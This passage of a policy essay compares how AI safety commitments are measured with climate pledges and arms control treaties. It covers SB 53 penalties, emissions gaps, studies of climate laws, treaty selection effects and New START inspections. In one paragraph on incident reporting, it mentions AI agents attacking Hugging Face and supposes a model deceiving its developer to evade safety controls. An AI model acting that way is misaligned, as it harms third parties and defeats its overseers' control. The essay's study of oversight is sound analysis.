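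New York City has a similar problem with its own use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies to say which AI tools they use. In response to the audit, a city spokesman pointed out that the latest annual report had listed a record number of tools. Agencies may be reporting more honestly, or they may only be using more tools. The record doesn't resolve the auditors' concern, because the length of a self-reported list doesn't show how much is missing from it.

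### Enforcement of the frontier rules so far

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers that fail to publish the required documents, make materially false statements about their compliance or fail to report an incident, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These developers have yearly revenues above $500 million, so a single penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Repeated violations or bad publicity could cost them much more.

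Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" before the law took effect. California therefore planned for more technical help than New York City had for its hiring law. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law.

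By the start of December 2026, neither California nor the EU appears to have announced a penalty under its rules for frontier models. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI is too new to show whether a court will punish a frontier developer or what the developer would then change.

The absence of penalties is weak evidence that developers are complying. Suppose a regulator would announce a penalty within 11 months in 10% of cases where a developer was breaking the rules, and never where it was complying. If compliance and violation seemed equally likely at the start, 11 months without a penalty would raise the probability of compliance from 50% to about 53%. New York City's experience suggests that 10% could be too high, at least for a regulator with few staff and little expertise.

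Some serious incidents may also fall outside SB 53's reporting duty. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury, but the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone. The attack might still count on other grounds, for example if the model had deceived its developer to get around safety controls. So developers could report few incidents even in a year when they lost control of their models several times.

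The frameworks' wording also makes enforcement harder. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A developer that writes "we may consider pausing" instead of "we will pause" has promised almost nothing that it could break. SB 53 may therefore give companies a reason to use the vague language that lowers their SaferAI ratings. A regulator could ask a developer to explain what its vague phrases commit it to, although SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish and follow their frameworks.

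The EU's code of practice goes further, because signatories have to give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The European Commission can object to a vague framework without waiting for an incident, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce an objection with a fine. It may already have asked developers for documents or told them to rewrite a framework without the public knowing, since neither step has to be announced.

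## Climate pledges, climate laws and emissions

Climate policy has a much longer record of promises than AI policy. Governments have promised to limit emissions since they adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, and scientists have estimated emissions throughout that time. Climate analysts publish separate numbers for pledges, the policies that carry them out and the resulting emissions, whereas people discussing AI often treat pledges, policies and the resulting safety as one thing.

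### Pledges, policies and emissions

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country agreed to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country writes its own pledge, known as a *nationally determined contribution*, and should submit a new one every five years. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), in its yearly *Emissions Gap Report*, and Climate Action Tracker, a project of two research organisations, regularly assess these pledges. They estimate what the world would emit if every country met its pledge, and what it would emit if governments kept their current policies and added no new ones. They compare both estimates with current emissions and with the emissions the Paris goals allow.

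The differences between these quantities have names. In 2025 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a plan to close the "ambition and implementation gaps", as Global Issues' *Deliver Emission Cuts, or Risk Locking the World Into ‘Catastrophic Warming’* (2025) reports. They can be written as follows:

ambition gap = emissions if countries meet every pledge − emissions that the temperature goal allows

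implementation gap = emissions under current policies − emissions if countries meet every pledge

The ambition gap is the larger problem at the moment. UNEP's 2026 summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), says that getting back to 1.5°C by 2100 after a limited overshoot would take a 45% cut in emissions between 2025 and 2035. The new pledges, fully carried out, would cut them by 11–15%. Emissions in 2035 would then be 16 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases above the 1.5°C path, even if poorer countries get the foreign help that some of their pledges depend on. They would be 6 billion tonnes above a path that keeps warming below 2°C.

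Both groups also estimate how much warming emissions would cause by 2100. The table combines UNEP's figures, as reported in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), with those in Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

| Assumption | UNEP | Climate Action Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Governments keep current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
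| Countries meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Countries also meet every net-zero target | 2.1°C | 1.9°C |

By UNEP's estimates, keeping every near-term pledge would lower warming by only 0.2°C and still leave it 1.1°C above the 1.5°C goal at the end of the century. All of these projections are uncertain. Climate Action Tracker's range for current policies is 2.2–3.4°C, much wider than the differences between the rows.

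A count of pledges would suggest far more progress than the cuts they promise. Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reports that 154 countries submitted plans between January 2024 and August 2026. Together the plans would cut emissions by 6% by 2035, while scientists consider a cut of roughly 60% from 2019 levels necessary to limit warming to 1.5°C. UNEP's figure of 11–15% is higher partly because it is measured from 2025, when emissions were higher than in 2019.

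UNEP puts global emissions for 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, give or take 5.5 billion. That is about 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, a difference far too small to tell whether emissions have stopped rising. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that average growth slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016. Over the past decade, according to UNEP, emissions fell in 63 countries and rose in 124, and the increases were four times as large as the cuts.

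### How a gap can close without any cut

The implementation gap seems to have shrunk recently because projected warming under countries' pledges rose. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.8°C of warming on current policies and 2.3–2.5°C if countries met their pledges, a difference of 0.3–0.5°C. A year later the difference was 0.2°C, and the current-policy figure was still 2.8°C.

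This happened largely because the US left the Paris Agreement. UNEP replaced the US pledge in its calculation with a projection of current US policy, which by definition has no implementation gap. Mail & Guardian reports that, without this change, there was little overall progress in bringing policies into line with pledges. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* adds that UNEP also revised its estimates of past emissions upward, which also worsened the outlook.

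A frontier developer can improve its record in the same way. Once Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, it could no longer break it, so a score for kept promises could rise without any change in how carefully the company trained its models. Measuring only whether companies keep their commitments gives them a reason to make easier ones. Climate analysts can detect this because they also measure ambition, and because the US still appears in the emissions figures. The US government asked UNEP to remove US data from the 2025 report, according to *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, e-mc2.gr's repost of an Inside Climate News article. UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, called that "obviously impossible", since there is only one atmosphere.

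Some pledges are easy to keep from the start. UNEP expects only six G20 members to meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Turkey. But NDTV reports that Turkey's emissions rose more in 2025 than those of any country except the US. India's target concerns emissions relative to the size of its economy, so it can meet the target while its total emissions grow. If a country's target allows more emissions than its current policies would produce, Climate Action Tracker uses the policy projection instead of the target.

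Methods also change, as they did for the AI Index's count of laws. UNEP's projection of warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C in its 2024 report to 2.8°C in its 2025 report. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* notes that a change in the calculation explains a third of the drop. UNEP published that fraction, so readers could subtract it from the total.

Emissions can also change for reasons unrelated to climate policy. Part of the small fall in 2025 came from a milder wildfire year. Axadle's *Report warns world faces ‘irrecoverable overshoot’ on warming without rapid action* gives an estimate that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4% in 2026, which the researchers attribute to solar and wind power and to the conflict in Iran. Judging climate policies therefore requires estimating how much of any change in emissions they caused, as well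 as measuring the change.

### Do countries with more climate laws emit less?

Researchers at the London School of Economics keep a database of climate laws around the world. They counted about 60 in 1997 and more than 1,200 by 2017. Global emissions rose for most of those 20 years, but they might have risen faster without the laws.

In *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2020), Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser tried to estimate how much climate laws reduce emissions. Their data covered 133 countries from 1999 to 2016. They used a regression, a statistical method, to estimate how a country's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output changed with the number of climate laws it had, holding other factors fixed. They counted laws from the previous three years separately from older ones.

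The method compares each country mostly with itself over time. If Sweden has always emitted less per dollar than Poland, that difference doesn't affect the result. Neither does a shock that hits every country in the same year, such as a global recession. The method tests whether a country's emissions fall, relative to the general trend, after it passes more laws.

On average, each new climate law lowered emissions per unit of output by 0.78% in the first three years and by 1.79% after that. A country with ten laws more than three years old would emit about a sixth less per unit of output than it would have without them. Eskander and Fankhauser estimated that climate laws cut global carbon dioxide emissions by 5.9 billion tonnes in 2016, more than the US emitted that year. They put the total reduction since 1999 at 38 billion tonnes, about one year of global emissions.

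This is the best evidence in any field covered here that a plain count of laws can be informative. But the effect varied widely. It came mainly from acts of parliament and from countries with a strong rule of law, while executive orders had less effect. A law seems to need a state that carries it out, and implementation is the second step in the results chain.

The study has several limits:

- **Outcome:** Emissions per unit of output can fall while emissions rise. If a law cuts the ratio by 1.79% in a year when the economy grows by 3%, the country still emits about 1.2% more.
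- **Cause:** Confounding is a problem here too. A country may have switched from coal to cheap gas for commercial reasons while its parliament was passing laws, and comparing a country with its own past doesn't remove influences that change over time.
- **Equal weights:** Like the AI tallies, the count gives major and minor laws the same weight.
- **Extrapolation:** The global total assumes that a country's twentieth law does as much as its second.
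- **Borders:** National figures can miss carbon leakage, in which production moves to countries with weaker rules.

The second limit is the most serious, because some of the 38 billion tonnes is probably due to changes that would have happened anyway. The estimate still has some value, since the researchers controlled for some obvious alternative explanations, such as the state of the economy, and found that the effect grew over time, as one would expect of laws that take years to carry out.

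### Looking for the cuts first

In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (2024), published in *Science*, Annika Stechemesser, Nicolas Koch and colleagues searched for large drops in emissions and then asked which policies might explain them, rather than starting with each policy and asking what it did. Their data covered about 1,500 policies from 1998 to 2022 in 41 countries, across the buildings, electricity, industry and transport sectors.

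The researchers first estimated the emissions they would expect from each country in a sector, given factors such as its population and economic output and the trend in comparable countries. They then used an algorithm to find years in which emissions fell well below that level and stayed there, which they call breaks. The algorithm had no data on when governments had introduced policies, so the researchers couldn't bias the search towards policies they favoured. Finally, they checked whether a government had introduced or tightened a policy around the time of each break.

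They found 69 breaks and matched 63 of them to policies. Together these cut emissions by 0.6 to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. According to Xinhua's *联合国环境署：全球减排有成效但力度仍不足* (2026), UNEP's 2026 report gives the same figures. The article describes the 63 cuts as falling within two years of a new or stronger policy.

Most of the successful cases involved a mix of policies. Bans and subsidies rarely produced large emissions cuts alone, but did so more often when combined with a carbon price or a tax. Examples include coal power in the UK and cars in Norway. Taxes were the main exception, as they often worked well alone.

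Many of the 63 breaks could have had a policy nearby by chance. The 1,500 policies are spread across 164 series, one for each of four sectors in 41 countries, which is about nine per series over 25 years. If governments had introduced them at random times, a given year would have at least one policy within two years on either side about 84% of the time, or about 67% counting only that year and the two before it. In the data, 91% of the breaks had a policy nearby. Governments often introduce policies in bunches, which makes chance matches rarer than these estimates, but a nearby policy is still weak evidence that it caused any single break. The pattern across cases is better evidence, since chance wouldn't explain why pricing appears so often in the successful policy mixes.

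The method also can't detect slow changes. A building code that affects only new houses might cut emissions by half a percent a year for 30 years and never produce a break.

### Why an average effect can hide policies that do little

Large effects were clearly rare in Stechemesser's study, whereas Eskander and Fankhauser found a measurable effect from the average law. Some people summarised Stechemesser's result as a success rate of about 4% (63 of 1,500 policies), which isn't quite right because many breaks had several policies behind them and a policy without a break may still have had a small effect.

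Both findings can be true. Imagine 100 laws in three different worlds.

| World | What the 100 laws do | Average cut per law | Large breaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Each cuts emissions by 0.79% | 0.79% | 0 |
| B | 4 cut emissions by 15%, 96 by 0.2% | 0.79% | 4 |
| C | 4 cut emissions by 19.8%, 96 do nothing | 0.79% | 4 |

A regression on the number of laws gives the same result in all three worlds. A search for breaks can distinguish world A from the other two, but not B from C, because a 0.2% cut is too small to detect among ordinary yearly swings. Stechemesser's results make world A unlikely. It is still hard to say whether climate policy is closer to B or C.

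The difference affects how much a new law should count as good news. In world A, every new law is good news, though never very good. In world C, the typical law achieves nothing, so it matters whether the new law is like the four that achieve something. The average is a reasonable guide to what 1,000 more laws might do, if they resemble the first 1,000, but a poor guide to what the next one will do. The average also becomes unreliable once people start passing laws to raise the count, because the new laws will probably be weaker than the old.

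The two studies' totals, 38 billion tonnes and at most 1.8 billion, aren't directly comparable, because the first covers every law in 133 countries and the second covers only sudden large cuts in 41. Small effects from many laws probably explain part of the difference, and perhaps much of it. The larger figure probably also includes some cuts that would have happened without any law.

Evaluations of individual policies suggest that many reduce emissions. UNEP's 2026 report draws on more than 220 such evaluations, according to Mail & Guardian. Electricity policies cut emissions by 9% on average compared with what would have happened without them, and carbon taxes and trading schemes by 5–13%. But Meia Hora's *Pnuma* (2026) notes that the evaluations concentrate on a few countries, sectors and periods. Researchers may also prefer to study policies that looked important, so the average effect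 of all policies could be smaller.

### Which promises to believe

The last row of the warming table depends on net-zero targets, which are promises to emit no more greenhouse gas than is removed from the atmosphere, usually by around 2050. Most of the politicians who make these promises will have retired by then. Joeri Rogelj, Taryn Fransen and colleagues asked how far to trust them in *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk* (2023), also published in *Science*.

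One study rated 35 climate targets on whether they were legally binding, whether the government had published a credible plan for meeting them, and whether current policies already put emissions on a downward path over the next decade. About 90% of the targets received a rating of lower or much lower confidence, and only 12 were legally binding. The few that received higher confidence included those of the EU, the UK and New Zealand.

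The researchers then projected warming under different assumptions about which pledges would be met. If every country met its net-zero target, the central estimate for 2100 was 1.7°C. If they counted only the policies they were most confident in, it was 2.6°C, which is 0.9°C higher.

The ratings are structured judgements that nobody could check against results, because no country had reached the deadline for a typical net-zero target. A binding target can also fail if a later parliament repeals it. But the three tests are sensible, and an analyst can apply them long before the deadline.

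These tests would have been useful for judging Anthropic's pledge to pause. The pledge would have failed the first, because no law required the company to keep it, and probably the second, because by Anthropic's own account nobody yet knew how to meet the hardest security requirements. The third test, whether the quantity the promise concerns is already moving in the right direction, is harder to apply to an AI company because no one measures that quantity.

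### What AI policy lacks

The concepts of an implementation gap and an ambition gap also apply to AI. The researchers who scored companies on their White House commitments measured something like an implementation gap. SaferAI, which rated the text of the frontier safety frameworks, came closer to measuring ambition. A developer could keep every promise in a weak framework and still be dangerous, just as the world could meet every current climate pledge and still warm by 2.6°C. But AI has no agreed equivalent of the 1.5°C goal, because governments have never settled how much catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable.

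Three other things make the climate comparison possible.

Climate analysts measure all greenhouse gases in one unit, tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. A tonne of methane counts as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide because it traps about 28 times as much heat over a century. Over 20 years the figure would be around 80, so the unit rests partly on a convention. It still works because everyone uses the same convention and a tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted. AI has no common unit for comparing, say, a model that helps hackers with one that deceives its developers.

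Climate policy also has an emissions inventory. Countries can calculate most of their carbon dioxide emissions from fuel records, because burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kg wherever it happens. Total global greenhouse gas emissions are uncertain by about 9%, mostly because other gases and land use are harder to measure. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from well under 1% to more than 50%, and checking records can't settle the disagreement. AI incident counts are the closest equivalent to an inventory, but they provide little information about disasters that haven't happened.

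The third is a baseline. Climate analysts can compare a country's emissions with its 2019 level, or with those of similar countries that lacked a policy. AI has few comparisons of either kind, and models changed so much between 2023 and 2026 that the effects of policy are hard to separate from those of new technology.

Eskander and Fankhauser also had data on 133 countries over 18 years, or 2,394 country-years. If random events move the outcome by about 5% in each country-year, averaging all 2,394 would leave an error of about 0.1 percentage points, small enough to detect an effect of 0.78%. Ten frontier developers over three years would give 30 observations and an error of about 0.9 points, larger than the effect. Real regressions are messier, but even with a perfect measure of AI risk, researchers would need much larger effects or many more years of data.

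Today's AI tallies may prove more useful by 2040, as the tally of climate laws did. The London researchers were counting climate laws years before anyone could say what the laws achieved. Their tally became useful because someone had recorded when each law passed, in which country and in what form. The same could happen with AI, especially if trackers record when a duty takes effect, whether it binds anyone and when legislators weaken it. Researchers would then code Colorado's two AI laws as a postponement and a replacement in their regressions.

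The objection is right about keeping records, but the climate tally became evidence only because researchers could compare it with emissions. National emissions estimates for 1999 already existed when the study began, and older ones can be reconstructed from fuel statistics. Much of the equivalent information about AI will disappear unless someone collects it now. A researcher in 2040 might still be able to measure how easily people could get dangerous information from a 2026 model, if the developer has kept the weights and allows the test, but no one will be able to count the near misses that companies didn't record in 2026.

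## Arms control signatures and compliance

Nearly every country has joined the treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but several members broke the rules in secret, some of them for decades. A count of members therefore overstates compliance. Anyone with a country's fuel records can check most of its climate promises, but arms control has no such inventory, because a government that breaks a weapons treaty hides the evidence.

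### Three treaties and their hidden breaches

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Within about two years, Soviet officials set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation, to expand a secret weapons programme. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

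In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. US officials suspected the truth, but Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme's existence in 1992, 20 years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

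Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under threat of US air strikes, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The convention requires members to declare their chemical weapons stocks and facilities, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations and watch the destruction. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014.

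In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the government responsible, partly because impurities in the sarin matched an ingredient from Syria's declared stockpile. So the inspections helped to prove the breach, although it came to light because people died. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW reported more than 100 suspected sites, far more than Assad had declared. Even so, removing 1,300 tonnes of chemicals was an achievement, and a yes-or-no measure of compliance would not record it.

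The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars all other members from acquiring them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects members' nuclear sites. For the first two decades its inspectors mostly checked material that members had declared, so undeclared work elsewhere could go undetected.

| Member | Joined | Secret work exposed | How it came to light |
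|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1969 | 1991 | Inspections after the Gulf War, with help from a defector |
| Iran | 1970 | 2002 | An exiled opposition group named secret sites |
| Libya | 1975 | 2003 | Western intelligence and the seizure of centrifuge parts at sea |
| North Korea | 1985 | 1992 | Inspectors' plutonium samples contradicted its declaration |

Iraq was the most embarrassing case for the IAEA, because Iraq did some of its secret nuclear work at Tuwaitha, a site the agency's inspectors visited regularly. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and lets them look for traces of undeclared material. Each member decides whether to accept it.

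Routine inspection exposed only one of the four. That count may understate the value of inspections, because the table can't include countries that decided not to cheat for fear of inspectors. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington security think tank CSIS, makes the case for the treaty on the grounds that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, and that only North Korea has withdrawn. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, three years after leaving.

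### When high compliance means little

Despite these breaches, most states keep most of their treaties. By the 1990s some scholars had concluded from this that treaties work well with little enforcement, and that most failures come from vague wording or weak administration. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that the good record might only show that states sign treaties that are easy to keep.

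Downs and colleagues compare treaties to school orchestras. A school board member cuts rehearsals, counts the wrong notes at concerts and finds no more than in a rival district. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose their treaties, so judging a compliance rate requires knowing the treaty's *depth*, which Downs and colleagues define as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

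The first example from arms control is SALT I, the US–Soviet agreement of 1972, which froze the number of launchers for land-based long-range missiles. The US was building no new ones at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had under construction. SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Complying with these limits required little restraint.

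Later treaties made much deeper cuts. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of weapons, and START I reduced the warheads it covered by about 40%. But the Soviet Union was collapsing, and a new Russia might have cut its forces anyway. Downs and colleagues point out that nobody would measure what NATO achieved by comparing Germany's behaviour in the alliance with its behaviour during the Second World War. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit working on nuclear risks, links a series of treaties to the fall in the world's nuclear stockpile from 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but some of that fall might also have happened without them.

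Deep treaties also give states more reason to cheat. The Washington Naval Treaty, in force from 1923, was unusually ambitious. Downs and colleagues note that it had the most compliance problems of any arms control agreement. One Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. According to a historian they cite, the US failed to detect most of Japan's violations, so an observer at the time would have overestimated compliance.

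In an illustrative model, two countries each charge 100% tariffs and agree to lower them. A country that cheats gains for one period before the other retaliates. For a 5% cut, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to make both comply. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the retaliation has to last longer. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

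An acknowledged weakness of the argument is that measuring a treaty's depth requires guessing what would have happened without it, and the measure used is crude. A shallow treaty can also be worth having if it makes rivals more predictable. Still, it is useful to ask how much an AI commitment changes what would have happened anyway. The Seoul promise to have a safety framework had almost no depth for companies that already had one.

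### The selection effect in numbers

Comparing members with non-members can also give a treaty too much credit, because the countries that join may be the ones least likely to seek weapons anyway. Suppose that 80 out of 100 countries have little interest in nuclear weapons, and each has a 2% chance of starting a weapons programme in the next 20 years. The other 20 are tempted, and each has a 50% chance. If all 100 were offered a treaty that had no effect, most of the uninterested countries would sign, since they would give up nothing they want, and most of the tempted ones would stay out.

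| | Signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Uninterested countries | 76 | 4 |
| Tempted countries | 4 | 16 |
| Expected weapons programmes | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Share starting a programme | 4.4% | 40.4% |

In this example, non-signatories are about nine times as likely as signatories to start a programme, even though the treaty has no effect. If the treaty instead halved the risk for tempted countries that signed, the signatories' rate would fall from 4.4% to 3.2%. The treaty would prevent one programme on average, but a simple comparison with non-signatories would give an estimate of about 30.

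Selection can also hide a real effect. Suppose allies press all 20 tempted countries to sign, along with 40 uninterested ones, and the treaty again halves the risk for the tempted. About 9.7% of signatories would start a programme, compared with 2% of non-signatories, even though the treaty would have prevented five programmes. An AI law that covers only the riskiest developers could look ineffective for the same reason.

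### Do treaties constrain or screen?

Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, looked for this effect in a treaty with better data than arms control treaties have. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, countries promise not to restrict payments abroad for things such as imports. In her data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories had restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%.

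Much of that difference existed before countries signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over about four years before signing, partly because the Fund usually urged a country to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions.

Beth Simmons, a political scientist, had already adjusted for measurable differences such as economic growth, and found that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Von Stein also tried to adjust for factors that can't be measured, such as how committed a government is to open markets. She estimated separate equations for who signs, how signatories behave and how non-signatories behave, and allowed unmeasured factors to link the decision to sign with later behaviour. In this model, signing made new restrictions 13 percentage points less likely for countries that had just lifted theirs, but the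 effect had almost disappeared by the second year. She attributed between 31% and 95% of the earlier estimate to selection, and concluded that the treaty mainly screens countries, making entry hard enough to keep out those that wouldn't comply.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen and constrain. If a country drops its restrictions early because it intends to sign, the treaty deserves some credit. They also found that one variable in von Stein's model predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes the method's estimates unreliable. When they removed the correction for selection and kept her other choices, the first-year effect was 13.7 points, compared with 9.8 with the correction. By that measure, selection explained just over a quarter of the effect, and much of the remaining gap came from other choices,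 such as how to allow for the passage of time. Their own preferred method gave results close to Simmons's original ones.

Simmons and Hopkins make the stronger technical argument, but their result accounts only for measurable differences between signers and non-signers, so it can't rule out the hidden ones that worried von Stein. Either way, a signature can predict good behaviour without causing it. For AI, signatures would then help people decide which companies to trust, but would be almost no help in estimating how much safer signing made anyone.

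### Estimating the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu studied the same problem for nuclear weapons in 2016. Of the 13 earlier statistical studies they listed, six linked the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* estimates how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its observable circumstances. It then pairs members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. In the example above, this would mean comparing tempted signatories with tempted non-signatories, as long as temptation shows up in the data. The paper puts the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, a nearly sixfold difference.

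The data often don't show whether a country was tempted to build nuclear weapons. CSIS describes three types of member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some never wanted the weapons, some wanted them but joined under pressure and were then held back by inspections and the threat of sanctions, and others joined under one government and regretted it under the next. Iran fits the last type fairly well, because the Shah's government ratified the treaty and the Islamic Republic did the secret nuclear work. All three types have reason to claim they never wanted the weapons, so two countries with the same score may have had very different plans.

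The data are also limited. Few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some programmes began, so recoding a handful of cases can change a study's findings. CSIS concludes that statistics may never settle the question, but still calls this the most credible statistical estimate so far, because an unmeasured factor would need to have quite a large effect to reverse the result. A smaller one could still mean the true effect is well below sixfold.

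Researchers who tried the same approach on AI companies would have even fewer cases to pair up. They would most need to match companies on how careful they are in private, which is what companies have the most reason to misrepresent.

### What inspectors and data exchange add

Governments don't have to rely on such inferences when they can verify compliance directly. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had some of the most thorough checks. It took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total.

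Satellite images can show how many missile silos and bombers a country has, but not how many warheads a missile carries. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the US has 400 deployed land-based missiles with one warhead each, and about half of them could carry three. Fully loaded, the 400 missiles would carry about 800 warheads and look the same from space.

Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data and then checked it. According to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*, they sent about 2,000 notifications a year and a complete set of data every six months, and each side carried out up to 18 inspections a year. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how inspectors counted warheads. Each side had already told the other how many warheads were on each missile, and the inspectors chose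 a missile to check at short notice. The host could cover the warheads to protect secrets, but had to let the inspectors see how many there were.

The data exchange made the visit much more informative because the inspector could compare the number of warheads on a missile with the number declared. Finding four warheads on a missile declared to carry three would expose a false declaration. Without the exchange, the inspector would learn only that the missile carried four.

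Up to ten of the 18 inspections a year could include a warhead count. If a country secretly put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, ten random checks would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of those missiles, and 20 checks over two years would have about an 88% chance. If it put them on only 1% of its missiles, the chance with ten checks would be less than 10%. That is tolerable for arsenals this large, because a few extra warheads hardly change the balance.

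### How New START ended in stages

New START expired on 5 February 2026, but most of the checking had stopped years earlier. Inspections ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In early 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, and Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The US stopped sending its own in response. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports that some people already regarded the treaty as a "zombie".

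The treaty's limits seem to have held after inspections stopped. The Federation of American Scientists cites State Department reports that found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, although Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2024. US officials based that judgement on satellites and other intelligence, so it was less certain than it would have been with inspectors. Both countries may have shown restraint partly because they had planned their new weapons on the assumption that the limits would hold. If so, the treaty did more than screen for countries already willing to comply, because it shaped decisions that were expensive to reverse.

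New START's legal limit on deployed US and Russian strategic warheads ended in February 2026, along with its ban on interfering with the other side's satellites and its framework for restarting inspections. If both countries loaded as many warheads as they could, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. The Federation of American Scientists considers that highly unlikely, but expects planners on both sides to rely more on worst-case assumptions.

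Nothing had replaced New START as of 20 October, according to *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026), a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Putin and China's Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. A tally of treaties in force would have counted New START as one treaty both in 2019, when inspections and data exchanges were taking place, and in 2025, when neither was. The Shenzhen agreement would have added to a tally of declarations in the year that the last binding limit lapsed.

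### What an AI inspector could count

Some parts of AI development are physical, as missiles are. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity. The table compares the checks in New START with their nearest AI equivalents.

| New START | Nearest AI equivalent | What the AI check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting silos and bombers by satellite | Finding large data centres from satellite images and power use | What the computers are doing |
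| Counting warheads on site | Counting chips, or the computation used in a training run | How capable the resulting model is |
| Exchanging data and notifications | Reporting large training runs before they start | Runs that the developer doesn't report |
| Checking a missile's identification number | Comparing a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with the version that evaluators tested | Copies held elsewhere |

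Hardware counts are a weaker measure of danger in AI than in arms control. Each extra warhead adds a roughly known amount of destructive power. But the same chips can train a model that designs medicines or one that helps people break into computers, and better training methods let developers get more capability from the same number of chips each year.

Small violations matter more for AI than for nuclear arms. Inspectors can tolerate missing a few warheads, but a single stolen copy of a model's weights could give a criminal group everything the original can do. A sampling scheme that fails nine times in ten to detect cheating on 1% of missiles would be poorly suited to finding that copy.

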